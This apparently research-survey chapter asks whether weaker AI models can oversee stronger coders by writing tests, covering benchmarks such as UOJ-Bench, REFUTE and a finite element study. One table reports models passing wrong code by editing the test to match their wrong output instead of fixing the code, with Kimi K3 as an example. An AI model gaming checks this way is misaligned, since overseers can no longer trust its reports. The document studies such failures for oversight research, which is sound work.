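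This property isn't enough on its own. A function that returned [1,4], [4,5] unmerged would cover exactly the right points but break the rule about shared endpoints. Requiring each output interval to start strictly after the previous one ends would catch that bug. Together, the two properties allow only one output for any input. The properties a test writer thinks of usually allow some wrong outputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in order. A program that lost half of the list would pass.

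Software engineers call this property-based testing. The test writer supplies the property and a generator of legal inputs, and a library runs the program on perhaps a hundred of them. If one fails, the library reduces it to a smaller input that still fails, which makes the failure easier to understand.

A property can also relate two runs of the same program. Shifting every interval by 100 should shift the output by 100. The faulty function passes that test because it makes the same mistake in both runs. Reversing the number line exposes the bug. The input [1,10], [2,3] becomes [−10,−1], [−3,−2], and the output should be the mirror image of the original output. The faulty function returns [1,3] for the original input and [−10,−2] for the mirrored one, but the mirror image of [1,3] is [−3,−1]. At least one output must be wrong, and again the test writer didn't need to know the right answer.

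Naziri and colleagues tried this on large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, the Clang compiler and the PyTorch machine-learning library. In their tool, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read the documentation and code, wrote property-based tests, ran them and revised those whose failures it judged to be false alarms. One test queried PostgreSQL for both the nth value in a group of rows and the whole group as a list, then compared the two. They differed in a rare case involving tied rows. For cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule, the tool wrote a 92-line model of the rules in the manual, in effect a brute-force solution. It found that, for a job set to run every second day from Sunday, the command that lists run times also listed a Monday.

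Of the 180 bugs the researchers reported, 44 duplicated other people's recent reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three, and the rest were waiting for a reply. Opus 5 is a strong model, so this isn't an example of a weaker model testing a stronger one. But writing these tests took far less skill than writing a database or a compiler, since the documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests.

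Most of the failures were still false alarms. The researchers examined a random 30 of the 627 distinct failures and found only nine real bugs. In the other 21, the test expected the wrong behaviour or behaviour that the documentation had never promised. Some programs were also hard to test because they don't show the behaviour that a property is about. To learn how cronie reads a line of its schedule, for example, a test had to exceed one of the program's limits.

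Liu and colleagues compared tests written as programs, which can use brute force or check properties, with lists of inputs and fixed expected outputs. On the 170 short tasks, Qwen3-32B found 68.6% of the bugs with programs and 49.3% with lists. On Codeforces problems, lists did better, finding 67.1% of the bugs compared with 54.8% for programs. A third of the model's test programs for those problems failed a correct solution, compared with about a fifth of its lists. The researchers then trained a model with only 4 billion parameters, rewarding it for tests that a correct solution passed and a wrong one failed. It found 74.4% of the Codeforces bugs with programs and 72.2% with lists. So models can learn to write better tests, at least when a correct solution is available during training.

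Test programs have another advantage when the test writer wants many tests. Liu and colleagues found that the success of lists of expected outputs fell sharply as the lists grew, since each added output may be wrong. A test program that is right for one input is usually right for the next, so extra inputs add little risk of error.

### Disagreement between programs

If a problem allows only one answer for each input, and two programs return different answers to the same legal input, at least one of them is wrong. The weaker model can therefore write one or more ordinary solutions and look for inputs on which they differ from the stronger model's program. Chu and colleagues describe a tool of this kind, TrickCatcher, which generates variants of a program and runs them all on the same generated inputs. They note that someone still has to sort through the differences, and that the conclusions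 depend on how reliable the variants are.

As with false rejections, the sorting gets harder as the coder improves. Suppose the stronger model's program is wrong on 20 of 1,000 problems and the weaker model's on 300, independently, and that two wrong programs never give the same answers. The two models' programs will disagree on 314 problems, and the stronger model's program is wrong on only 20 of those, about 6%.

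A disagreement is still useful because it identifies a specific input to examine. Two programs that disagree about a list of fifty intervals may also disagree about a few of them. The tester can remove intervals one at a time, as long as the disagreement remains, until the case is small enough to settle by hand. For the faulty interval function, this always leaves a single nested pair. If the programs disagree only on large inputs, this won't produce a small enough case.

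A majority vote can also settle disagreements. Prasad and colleagues had their test writer predict each expected output eight times and kept the most common answer if it won more than half the votes. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the tests and used them to repair wrong programs, 37.5% of the repairs succeeded with voting and 26.2% without it. Han and colleagues combined ten votes from programs they ran with ten from outlines the model traced by reasoning. This raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy to 81.1%, from 74.2% when the model voted on answers it predicted directly.

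Voting relies on right answers agreeing and wrong ones differing. If the weaker model misreads a rule the same way each time, the wrong answer wins the vote. Han and colleagues point out a related weakness in using candidate programs to produce the tests that choose among them. Such tests add little when most candidates are right and mislead when most are wrong.

### A supplied reference solution

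All of these difficulties shrink if the test writer has a reference solution, because it then needs to write only inputs. Benchmarks normally supply one, so many published figures for test writers don't measure how well they predict expected outputs. New work by a strong model rarely comes with one, except when the model is writing a faster version of an existing program and the old version can serve as the reference. Older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop use the program under test as its own reference, recording its current outputs as the expected ones. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* notes that this assumes the code is already right. Such tests can catch later changes, but not bugs already in the code.

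Even a correct reference solution can mislead a tester when the input is illegal. On [5,2], which is illegal if every interval must start before it ends, the correct interval function returns [5,2] and the brute-force program returns an empty list. Both are correct on every legal input, but a tester who used either program as the reference would reject the other.

Liang and colleagues measured how far this can distort results. They made small automatic changes to test inputs that models had written and used a single accepted program to supply the expected outputs. The changes seemed to raise the share of wrong programs caught by 11 to 13 percentage points. Then they ran the chosen tests on other accepted programs and discarded every test on which these disagreed. The gain shrank to between −1.5 and 2.2 points. Two doctoral students independently judged 300 of the discarded inputs without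 knowing where they came from. Based on their judgments, the researchers estimate that about 94% of all discarded inputs were illegal and about 4% were legal. Disagreement between accepted programs therefore strongly suggests that an input is illegal but doesn't prove it.

### Validators and checkers

Contest organisers write an input validator, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. They also write an output checker, which determines whether an output is right. A checker matters when a problem has many right answers.

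Zhou and colleagues discuss a problem that gives the width and height of a box and a length K, and asks for two perpendicular line segments inside the box, each at least K long, with whole-number endpoints. The checker doesn't need a known solution, because it only has to confirm that the endpoints are whole numbers inside the box and that the segments are perpendicular and long enough. The validator is subtler because the problem statement promises that an answer exists, so it must reject inputs that have none. For a 4 by 4 box, K = 5 is legal because the two diagonals are perpendicular and about 5.66 long. K = 6 is illegal because no segment that long fits. A validator that only checked the permitted range of each number would accept both values of K.

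In *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a model writes a validator from the problem statement, and the system discards every test input that the validator rejects. Zhou and colleagues added a step that tests the validator itself. The model first writes 40 inputs, 10 legal and 30 that a small change would make legal. It then writes three validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. The system chooses a checker in the same way, from three candidates and 40 cases, each with a legal input, a plausible output that may be wrong, the reference solution's output and the right verdict. The same model writes the programs and the cases that test them, so if it misreads a constraint, the cases can contain the same mistake as the validators.

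The researchers tested the full system, including its generated inputs, on 7,538 problems with about 196,000 human-submitted programs. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it accepted 3.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 14.1% of the correct ones. Four existing collections of tests accepted 8–12% of the wrong programs and rejected 26–46% of the correct ones, which Zhou and colleagues attributed largely to illegal inputs. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, using GPT-5 instead of o3 and programs written by models, the system accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. It's hard to know what lowered the error rates, because the model, the problems and the submissions all changed. The exam made little difference on these problems. Without it, the system rejected 1.3% or 1.4% of correct programs instead of 1.2%, which is within the margin of error.

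*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin et al., 2026) finds faults in validators and checkers by attacking them. A model looks for illegal inputs that the validator accepts and for unusual but legal inputs that it rejects, such as one of the smallest permitted size. It also tests the checker with wrong outputs that look right and with right outputs that differ from the reference solution's. Whenever an attack succeeds, the model repairs the tool. A mistaken attack could lead the model to damage a good checker, so the system uses only tiny inputs when it labels an output as right. The attacking model must also write out its reasoning for a separate model to review.

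Shi and colleagues measured the effect of repairing validators and checkers on 1,000 problems that need a special checker. With the original tools, existing tests caught 82.2% of wrong programs and accepted 95.3% of correct ones. Repairing the validators lowered the share of wrong programs caught to 82.1%, because some had been failing only on illegal inputs, and barely changed the share of correct programs accepted. Repairing the checkers as well raised the shares to 84.0% and 96.6%. New inputs aimed at particular wrong programs raised the share caught much further, to 96.1%. So on these problems, weak inputs did more harm than bad validators and checkers.

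People had to write or fix the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on problems with a Codeforces difficulty rating above 2000, roughly the harder half of the scale. For these problems, verification is itself hard. If a problem statement guarantees that a network has a route visiting every point exactly once, the validator has to confirm that such a route exists. A checker may have to decide whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, or compute intersections of shapes to high precision. Experts also reviewed every repaired validator and checker before Shi and colleagues published a benchmark built with them. Such problems are a small share of all contest problems, but an overseer checking a much stronger model would meet them far more often.

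Both systems took their expected outputs from a known correct solution, so their error rates don't show what a weaker model could do without one. The validator carries over most directly to that case, because it needs only the problem statement.

### Tasks that leave no way round

Some bugs appear only on large inputs, where brute force is too slow to find the right answer. A running total stored in a signed 32-bit integer overflows only past 2,147,483,647, and if a program switches to a faster method for large inputs, small ones won't reveal bugs in that method. A tester can still detect a crash or an exceeded time limit without knowing the expected output, and can sometimes build the input from a known answer. For the interval problem, a tester can choose a million separate intervals, cut each into overlapping pieces, shuffle the pieces and check that the program puts the original intervals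 back together.

Checking properties doesn't work when no easily checked property distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a program must find the shortest delivery route through 200 towns. It's easy to check that a route visits every town and to add up its length, but neither shows that no shorter route exists. For eight towns, brute force can find the shortest route by trying all 5,040 orders from a given starting town, but a program whose routes are exact for eight towns and slightly too long for 200 will pass that comparison. The weaker model could still prove the program wrong by finding a shorter route, but it will seldom find one. A tester can often check a proposed solution directly, but has nothing to check when a program reports that no solution exists.

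A vague specification undermines all of these methods, because each depends on knowing what the program is meant to do. If the description of a search page asks for the most relevant results first, two programs can return different orders and both be defensible. A brute-force solution would only enforce the weaker model's interpretation. It is less clear how much vagueness harms model-written tests in practice. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had models derive expected results from business requirements alone, without the code or any examples. They found only weak correlations between a requirement's ambiguity and the accuracy of the expected results, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a sizeable effect.

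## Is finding a bug easier than solving the problem?

A test writer who can judge every output still has to find an input on which the program fails. If that search were always as hard as writing a correct program, a weaker model could check a stronger one only on problems it could solve itself.

### Arguments in both directions

A solver has to be right on every valid input, but a bug finder needs only one input on which the program is wrong. The bug finder can fail many times before finding that input, and it doesn't have to know why the program fails or how to fix it.

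Finding a bug can be hard because failing inputs may be rare. If a bug affects a fraction f of all inputs, a tester who picks inputs at random needs about 0.69/f tries for an even chance of hitting one that fails. For the interval function with endpoints from 0 to 9, that is about three tries. For a bug that affects one input in a billion, it is nearly 700 million, or eight days at a thousand runs a second. A solver doesn't have to find the rare inputs, or even notice that they are special, because a correct method handles them along with all the others. When random testing would take too long, the tester has to work out what the coder overlooked, which can require understanding the problem better than the coder did.

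*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug of this kind. A contest program works on a network and does its arithmetic modulo 998,244,353, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. To save time, it merges many links into one and stores two totals for the merged link, whose ratio it uses later. If the second total is a multiple of 998,244,353, it counts as zero and the ratio doesn't exist, but the program has no rule for that case. If these totals were effectively random, this would happen about once in a billion times. A user of the contest site built an input that causes it, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed to do so in 100 attempts.

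A tester can also find a bug without knowing how to solve the problem efficiently, or know how to solve it and still miss a bug. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses spanning trees as an example of a problem with a slow but easy solution. The task is to connect a set of towns by the cheapest set of roads. Six towns have 15 possible roads between them and need five, so a tester can try all 3,003 choices of five roads without knowing any fast method. That is enough to break a program that simply joins each town to its nearest neighbour, which can leave two distant pairs of towns unconnected to each other. Suppose instead that the program uses the right method but stores the total cost in a 32-bit integer, which overflows when the total is too large. A tester who knows the fast method can compute the right answer for any map, but will miss the bug unless they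 think to try very large costs.

### An early result that seemed to settle the question

In early 2025, Sinha and colleagues published REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests. For each one, the model had to write a short program that prints an input on which the submission fails. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting and able to run code, succeeded on about 9% of the submissions, although Sinha and colleagues estimated that it could solve 48.7% of such problems from scratch. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, an October 2026 paper on disproving mathematical statements, still cited these figures as a "sharp asymmetry".

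The figures don't show that finding bugs is harder than solving problems, because the 324 programs aren't typical wrong programs. Sinha and colleagues chose submissions that were hard to break. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 wrong programs fail on almost any sensible input, and a tester breaks all of those and 9 of the other 100. Its hack success is 91% overall but 9% once the easy programs are removed. Nobody removed the easy problems in the same way when measuring how often models solve problems.

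The 48.7% is also estimated from ratings, not counted from solved problems. Contest sites rate problems and competitors on the same scale, set so that a competitor solves a problem of equal rating about half the time. Under the usual formula, a competitor rated 200 points below the problem solves it 24% of the time, and one rated 200 points above it solves it 76% of the time. A moderate error in the model's rating would therefore change the estimate a lot.

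However, Xu and colleagues found that only 42 of the 324 submissions had errors that the contest site's standard tests miss. A fixed set of tests caught the other 282, so an able tester with enough inputs should find most of those bugs too. REFUTE does show that o3-mini was poor at finding bugs that need a well-chosen input. Comparing bug finding with solving requires measuring both on the same problems.

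### Solving and breaking programs on the same site

Xu and colleagues provided such measurements in June 2026 with UOJ-Bench. UOJ is a Chinese programming contest site where users can submit an input, called a hack, to show that another user's accepted program is wrong. The site checks that the input is valid, then runs both the accepted program and a reference solution on it. If their outputs differ, the hack succeeds, and the site adds the input to the problem's tests and reruns every accepted program on it.

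The benchmark's harder hacking task uses the 1,046 hacked programs that Deng and colleagues later reused, with at most ten per problem. The easier task uses 479 programs that had failed some standard tests. The solving task uses 672 problems from the same site, and a repair task asks models to fix wrong programs while changing no more than a tenth of the code. Each model had one attempt per item and couldn't run code, and the site's judging system decided whether each attempt succeeded.

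| Model | Solved the problem | Broke a program, easier set | Broke a program, harder set | Repaired a program, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 61.4% | 44.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.6% | 50.7% | 36.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 51.8% | 38.2% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 18.8% | 40.3% | 25.4% | 24.1% |
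| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 3.7% |

Every model broke the programs at a higher rate than it solved the problems. These scores are already old. Deng and colleagues measured 67% on the harder set for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 9% here for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 wrote only about 1,600 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, while Gemini wrote about 21,000.

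The columns still don't cover the same mix of problems, because popular problems with many hacked programs count several times in the hacking columns. A fairer comparison is possible for two models, because Xu and colleagues report their hack success separately for problems the model had and hadn't solved. Gemini 3 Pro broke 59.7% of the harder programs when it had solved the problem and 29.7% when it hadn't. Its overall rate was 44.2%, so it must have solved the problem behind about 48% of the programs. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the two rates were 33.3% and 17.0%, which implies that it solved the problem behind about 19% of the programs and broke 20% of them. For both models, finding the bug was about as hard as solving the problem, not five times as hard.

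The split also shows that being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee finding the bug in a program for it, or the reverse. Gemini had a working solution to the problem for about half of the programs, and it broke only three in five of those. It also broke almost a third of the programs for problems it had failed to solve. The difference between the two rates may partly reflect difficulty, since easy problems are easier to solve and bugs in programs for them are easier to find.

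Results on hard problems matter most for a weaker overseer. Xu and colleagues sorted the problems into four difficulty levels, the hardest comparable to the last problem of an international olympiad.

| Model | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Solve | 88.9% | 76.8% | 51.3% | 27.3% |
| | Break a program | 87.9% | 75.7% | 56.1% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Solve | 94.4% | 80.0% | 46.9% | 18.6% |
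| | Break a program | 87.9% | 63.3% | 45.2% | 31.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Solve | 77.8% | 40.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| | Break a program | 57.6% | 35.7% | 18.5% | 11.9% |

On easy problems, all three models solved problems more often than they broke programs. As the problems got harder, the solve rate fell much faster than the break rate, and on the hardest ones GPT-OSS-120B broke programs about eight times as often as it solved problems. That is encouraging, because a weaker model has to be useful as a tester on the problems it can't solve. But the harder set includes only programs with bugs that some user found, and programs with undiscovered bugs may be more common on the hardest problems. Some of the bugs in solutions to very hard problems may also be ordinary slips, such as an overflow, which a tester can find without understanding the method.

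The solving figures are probably too high as well. Models solved recent "hard" problems less often than old ones, which suggests they had seen published solutions to the old ones during training. Their success at hacking stayed about the same over the years. The site doesn't publish its test inputs, so there was less to memorise.

Gemini 3 Pro broke 56% of the programs that crash on some input, 48% of those that return a wrong answer and 35% of those that are too slow. To show that a program is too slow, a tester has to work out which legal input makes it run longest. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse on problems with several right answers (28%, compared with 46% for the rest), where the input has to make the program's output differ from all of them.

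### Many attempts, and who recognises the success

With up to 100 attempts at each program, Gemini 3 Pro found errors in 93 of 100 programs sampled from the harder set. This supports the argument that a bug finder can fail often and still be useful. Xu and colleagues also tested 5,060 accepted programs that had survived every test and every earlier hack, choosing more of them from problems with many past hacks. GPT-OSS-120B, which had solved only about one in eight of the benchmark's problems, eventually found errors in more than 10% of these programs. With ten attempts per program it found errors in 5.3%, and on 4,854 accepted programs drawn at random from the site it found errors in 4.1%. After the researchers submitted some of the inputs that exposed these errors to the live site, a few programmers received the automatic notice and fixed their code.

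So a model can find bugs that experts' tests missed, even in programs written for problems far too hard for it to solve. But the site rejected illegal inputs and had the correct outputs, help that a weaker overseer often lacks. Without a reference solution, an overseer would still have to work out which of a hundred outputs, if any, is wrong.

Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-120B feedback after each failed attempt, including the output of the program it was attacking, for up to ten rounds. This worked about as well as ten independent attempts. Feedback helped much more with repairs. Deng and colleagues' larger gain came from a setup in which the model could write and run its own programs, so the two results don't conflict.

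The ability to find a bug was also partly separate from the ability to fix it. Of the 216 programs in the harder repair set, Gemini 3 Pro both broke and repaired 62, broke but couldn't repair 37, repaired but couldn't break 42, and did neither with 75. A model can repair a program it can't break by recognising a common mistake. In C++, the remainder of a negative number can be negative, so careful programmers write `(a-b+m)%m` instead of `(a-b)%m`. A model can make that change by habit without finding an input for which a is smaller than b. Overall, Gemini 3 Pro repaired slightly more programs than it broke (104 and 99), while the weaker GPT-OSS-120B broke 49 and repaired only 21.

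### Choosing inputs when someone else supplies the outputs

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied the choice of inputs in isolation. They used 200 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site that labels the problems in its beginner contests from A (easiest) to F. For each problem, they asked four models from late 2024 and early 2025 to explain a solution in words, write the program, and write a generator of 50 varied test inputs. The official solution then computed the expected outputs. They scored the tests by verifier accuracy on wrong programs that people had submitted.

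The scores for explaining and programming both fell as the problems got harder. The score for tests fell on the middle problems, C and D, but rose again on E and F, and was sometimes the highest of the three on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle problems have the most special cases, while the hard ones depend on choosing the right algorithm, so ordinary inputs expose a wrong choice. That is plausible, but the hard problems may also have attracted fewer wrong submissions, which alone would raise verifier accuracy.

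Seeing a correct explanation of the solution hardly improved the models' tests, but seeing a correct program clearly improved them, especially on E and F. The researchers think this is because an explanation is too general to identify the special cases, which appear only in the details of the code. If they are right, a tester who understands the idea behind a solution may still not know where programs that use it go wrong.

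They also ran each model's programs on its own tests. The programs passed up to 5% more often than on the official tests when the official solution supplied the expected outputs, and up to 40% more often when the model supplied them. Some programs passed all of the model's own tests on F problems it had never solved. The inputs were a little too easy, but the bigger problem was that the model's expected outputs contained the same mistakes as its programs.

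Zhang and colleagues conclude that model-written programs fail in very similar ways. They recorded which tests each wrong program passed and failed, then scored each pair of programs from −1 (opposite results) to 1 (identical results). Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, and pairs of human-written ones were much less alike. A score above 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that two programs share failures, because tests that both pass also count as agreement. For example, two programs that each fail 2 of 50 tests, with no failures in common, agree on 46 tests and differ on 4, so they score (46 − 4)/50 = 0.84. The comparison with human-written programs is more informative, though it also depends on how many tests the programs fail. Combining tests from different models raised the test score, which suggests that the models overlooked different things, at least when they wrote tests.

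### Fifteen models, 17 engineering tasks

All of this evidence comes from contests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) compared the two skills in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates. The method divides the structure into a mesh of small pieces and solves equations that link them. The researchers wrote 17 tasks, each with a detailed specification of one function, and gave them to 15 models in November 2026 or shortly before.

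In one half of the study, the models wrote the function, which counted as correct if it matched a reference solution on a fixed set of inputs. In the other half, they wrote tests, given the specification and a name and description for each test. A test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference solution and rejected every wrong version the researchers had prepared for it, so the model had to supply correct expected results as well as inputs that exposed the bugs. Each model had five trials per task and couldn't run any code. For six of the models, the researchers also measured how often the function was correct when the model could run it, write its own checks and revise it before submitting. The last column shows those results for the simpler of the two setups they tried.

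| Model | Correct code | Successful tests | Correct code after running its own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 58.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.8% | 54.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 42.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% | 75.3% |
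| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% | 72.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 44.4% | – |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 40.0% | 47.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% | 65.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code but ranked eighth at writing tests, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests. GPT-5.6 Luna is the most interesting case for oversight because it ranked third at writing tests, even though it wrote correct code far less often than Fable (54.1% against 87.1%).

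On some tasks, models are much better at testing code than at writing it. One task asks for the shape functions of a Specht triangle, a type of mesh piece for thin plates. Shape functions describe how the plate bends between the corners of a piece. Only 4 of the 75 attempts at the code were correct, two by Fable and two by Gemini 4 Argon, yet on average 85% of the tests succeeded. Five models never wrote the function correctly, but all of their tests succeeded. This is likely because shape functions have known properties, such as being 1 at one corner and 0 at the others, which a tester can check without deriving the formulas.

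Solving the problem was easier than testing solutions when the task was to calculate how a whole plate bends and the prompt supplied all five helper functions, including the shape functions. The models only had to combine these functions, and 73 of 75 attempts were correct. But nine of the 15 models wrote no successful test in five trials each, and the average success rate for tests was about 13%.

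Fable's 49.9% also combines very different results across tasks. All of its tests succeeded on six tasks and none did on five. On one vibration problem, it scored 100% when the prompt supplied no helper functions and 0% when it supplied all of them, though both versions ask for the same function. With so few tasks and no chance to run tests before submitting them, a model can lose several points by repeating one mistake. Hamdi and colleagues also warn that the two percentages are calculated by different rules, so Fable's lower score for tests doesn't prove that testing is harder for it than coding. It is safer to compare the models' order in each column.

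### Why the models' own checks passed wrong code

Writing good tests does not seem to help a model correct its own code. Luna writes good tests, but being able to run checks raised its score by only 3.5 percentage points, from 54.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the second-worst test writer, doubled its score from 32.9%. Its lower starting score left it more room to improve, but Luna also had room to gain much more than it did. In the second setup, which used an existing coding agent called OpenHands, Luna gained 2.4 points.

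Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 submissions from the two setups that were finished but wrong. Every model had checked its work before submitting. Luna produced 68 of the 249, more than any other model. Three language models classified what had gone wrong with the checking, and GPT-6 Astra decided the cases where they disagreed. A submission can appear in more than one row.

| Weakness in the checking | Share of the 249 | Example |
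|---|---|---|
| The checks left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tried its solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a solver because a matrix was symmetric and rigid movements behaved as they should |
| The code and the expected results shared a mistake | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
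| The model changed the test instead of the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The model changed the code after its last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests had passed |
| The tests tolerated too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

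The three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, so the shares are rough. The sample also included only failures. Models that submitted correct code may have left out relevant cases just as often and had no bug for a better check to find. The table therefore shows how wrong code got through, but not how much a given weakness raises the risk.

In the second row, the models relied on properties that wrong solvers can also have. On the Specht task, checking properties was probably enough to reject the wrong versions that the researchers had prepared, but it may not have been enough to reject those that models wrote.

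### One model codes and another approves

Hamdi and colleagues separated the two jobs by making one model the coder and another the tester, and they tried Fable and Astra in both roles. The tester received the specification and a compiled copy of the program, which it could run but not read. It wrote tests, kept them from one version to the next, and sent the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester could approve the final program.

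In one trial, Fable wrote a solver for a rubber-like material and checked it against an exact solution for uniform stretching. The two agreed to about ten decimal places. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra added a test that shifted the whole edge of the object by the same amount, which should shift every interior point equally, but one point moved wrongly. Fable traced this to an error in a derivative and corrected it. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had by then, as well as the researchers' own evaluation.

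With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 92.9% of the submitted programs were correct, compared with 82.4% for Astra's single-pass code. With the roles reversed, 88.2% were correct, compared with 87.1% for Fable alone. The larger gain came with Fable as the tester, although its tests had succeeded much less often than Astra's in the single-pass comparison. The experiment didn't include either model with code execution but without a partner, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the second model and how much from running code and trying again.

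Fable and Astra are about equally strong, so this doesn't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one, but it does show what happens when a problem is too hard for the tester. Across the two arrangements, the testers approved 170 programs, of which 16 were wrong. Fifteen of the wrong programs came from two tasks that require the Specht shape functions, which neither model could reliably get right. Eight of the ten approved programs were wrong on the task of writing those functions, and seven of ten were wrong on the version of the plate problem that supplies no helper functions, where a model has to write the Specht functions itself. On the other 15 tasks, which at least one of the two models could handle, 149 of 150 approved programs were correct.

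Both models had scored 100% for tests on the Specht task, because their tests rejected every wrong version the researchers had prepared. Yet as testers they approved eight wrong programs out of ten. A score against prepared wrong programs therefore doesn't measure how well a model will catch the mistakes a strong coder makes on a hard problem.

### How far the two skills come apart

The two studies that measured both skills differ on how closely they are related. Across the eight models in UOJ-Bench, the correlation between solving problems and breaking the harder programs works out to 0.97. Across the 15 models in the finite element study, the correlation between performance on code and on tests is 0.46. Much of the difference is due to OpenAI's three models, which ranked in the top three for tests but between second and eleventh for code. Among the other 12 models, the correlation is 0.70.

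The studies may disagree partly because the models in UOJ-Bench varied so widely in ability. They solved between 2% and 39% of the problems, and almost any two coding skills will rise together over that range. The tasks also differed. In UOJ-Bench, the model saw a particular wrong program and the site judged the output. In the finite element study, the model had to write tests and supply the expected results without seeing any program, so it could fail in more ways. Training on test writing may also have helped OpenAI's models in particular.

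*TestSuiteBench* (2026) adds a third comparison, in which coding agents wrote both a program and a test suite from the same specification. Most of the agents' programs passed 86–93% of the reference tests, but their test suites had mutation scores of only 38–56%. *TestSuiteBench* calls this a gap in the agents' capabilities, but the two measures aren't on the same scale. A program that passes 90% of the tests is still wrong, so the share of fully correct programs could be much lower than 86–93%, and nobody knows what mutation score would correspond to the same level of skill. The result does show that agents can write mostly correct programs from a specification without writing thorough tests from it.

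On this evidence, how well a model solves problems is a useful but rough guide to how well it tests. On the hardest contest problems, models are better at finding bugs than at solving the problems, provided that something else judges the outputs, and the early claim that they are far worse at finding bugs doesn't hold up. A weaker coder can also write better tests than a stronger one, as Luna did, so an overseer should choose a test writer by measuring how good its tests are. That advantage is least certain when the coder's mistake concerns something the tester doesn't understand either, as with the Specht functions.

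## How much do tests improve as the test writer gets stronger?

An overseer choosing among several test writers needs to know how much a better one would help. The simplest way to find out is to give many models the same incorrect programs and count how many each model can write a failing test for.

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 models in this way. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, contains 500 problems from 2024 Codeforces contests and 200 wrong submissions for each. In the fault coverage task, the model reads only the problem statement and writes a set of inputs. Its score is the share of wrong submissions that fail on at least one input (the detection rate). In the fault exposure task, the model reads one wrong program and has a single attempt to write an input that breaks it. Its score is the share of attempts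 that succeed (hack success). Two competitors with Codeforces ratings of 2080 and 2237 did both tasks on 20 of the problems. The table gives their results and those of ten models.

| Test writer | Detection rate, 1 input | Detection rate, 20 inputs | Hack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
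| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 92.1% | 41.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 37.3% | 78.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 79.1% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.8% | 90.9% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.4% | 88.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 73.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.2% | 73.1% | 29.0% |

Model size did not predict hack success well. Within the Qwen2.5 family, hack success fell from 35.0% at 7 billion parameters to 29.0% at 72 billion, the lowest score of all 19 models. The four best models all reason at length before answering, and one of them has only 8 billion parameters.

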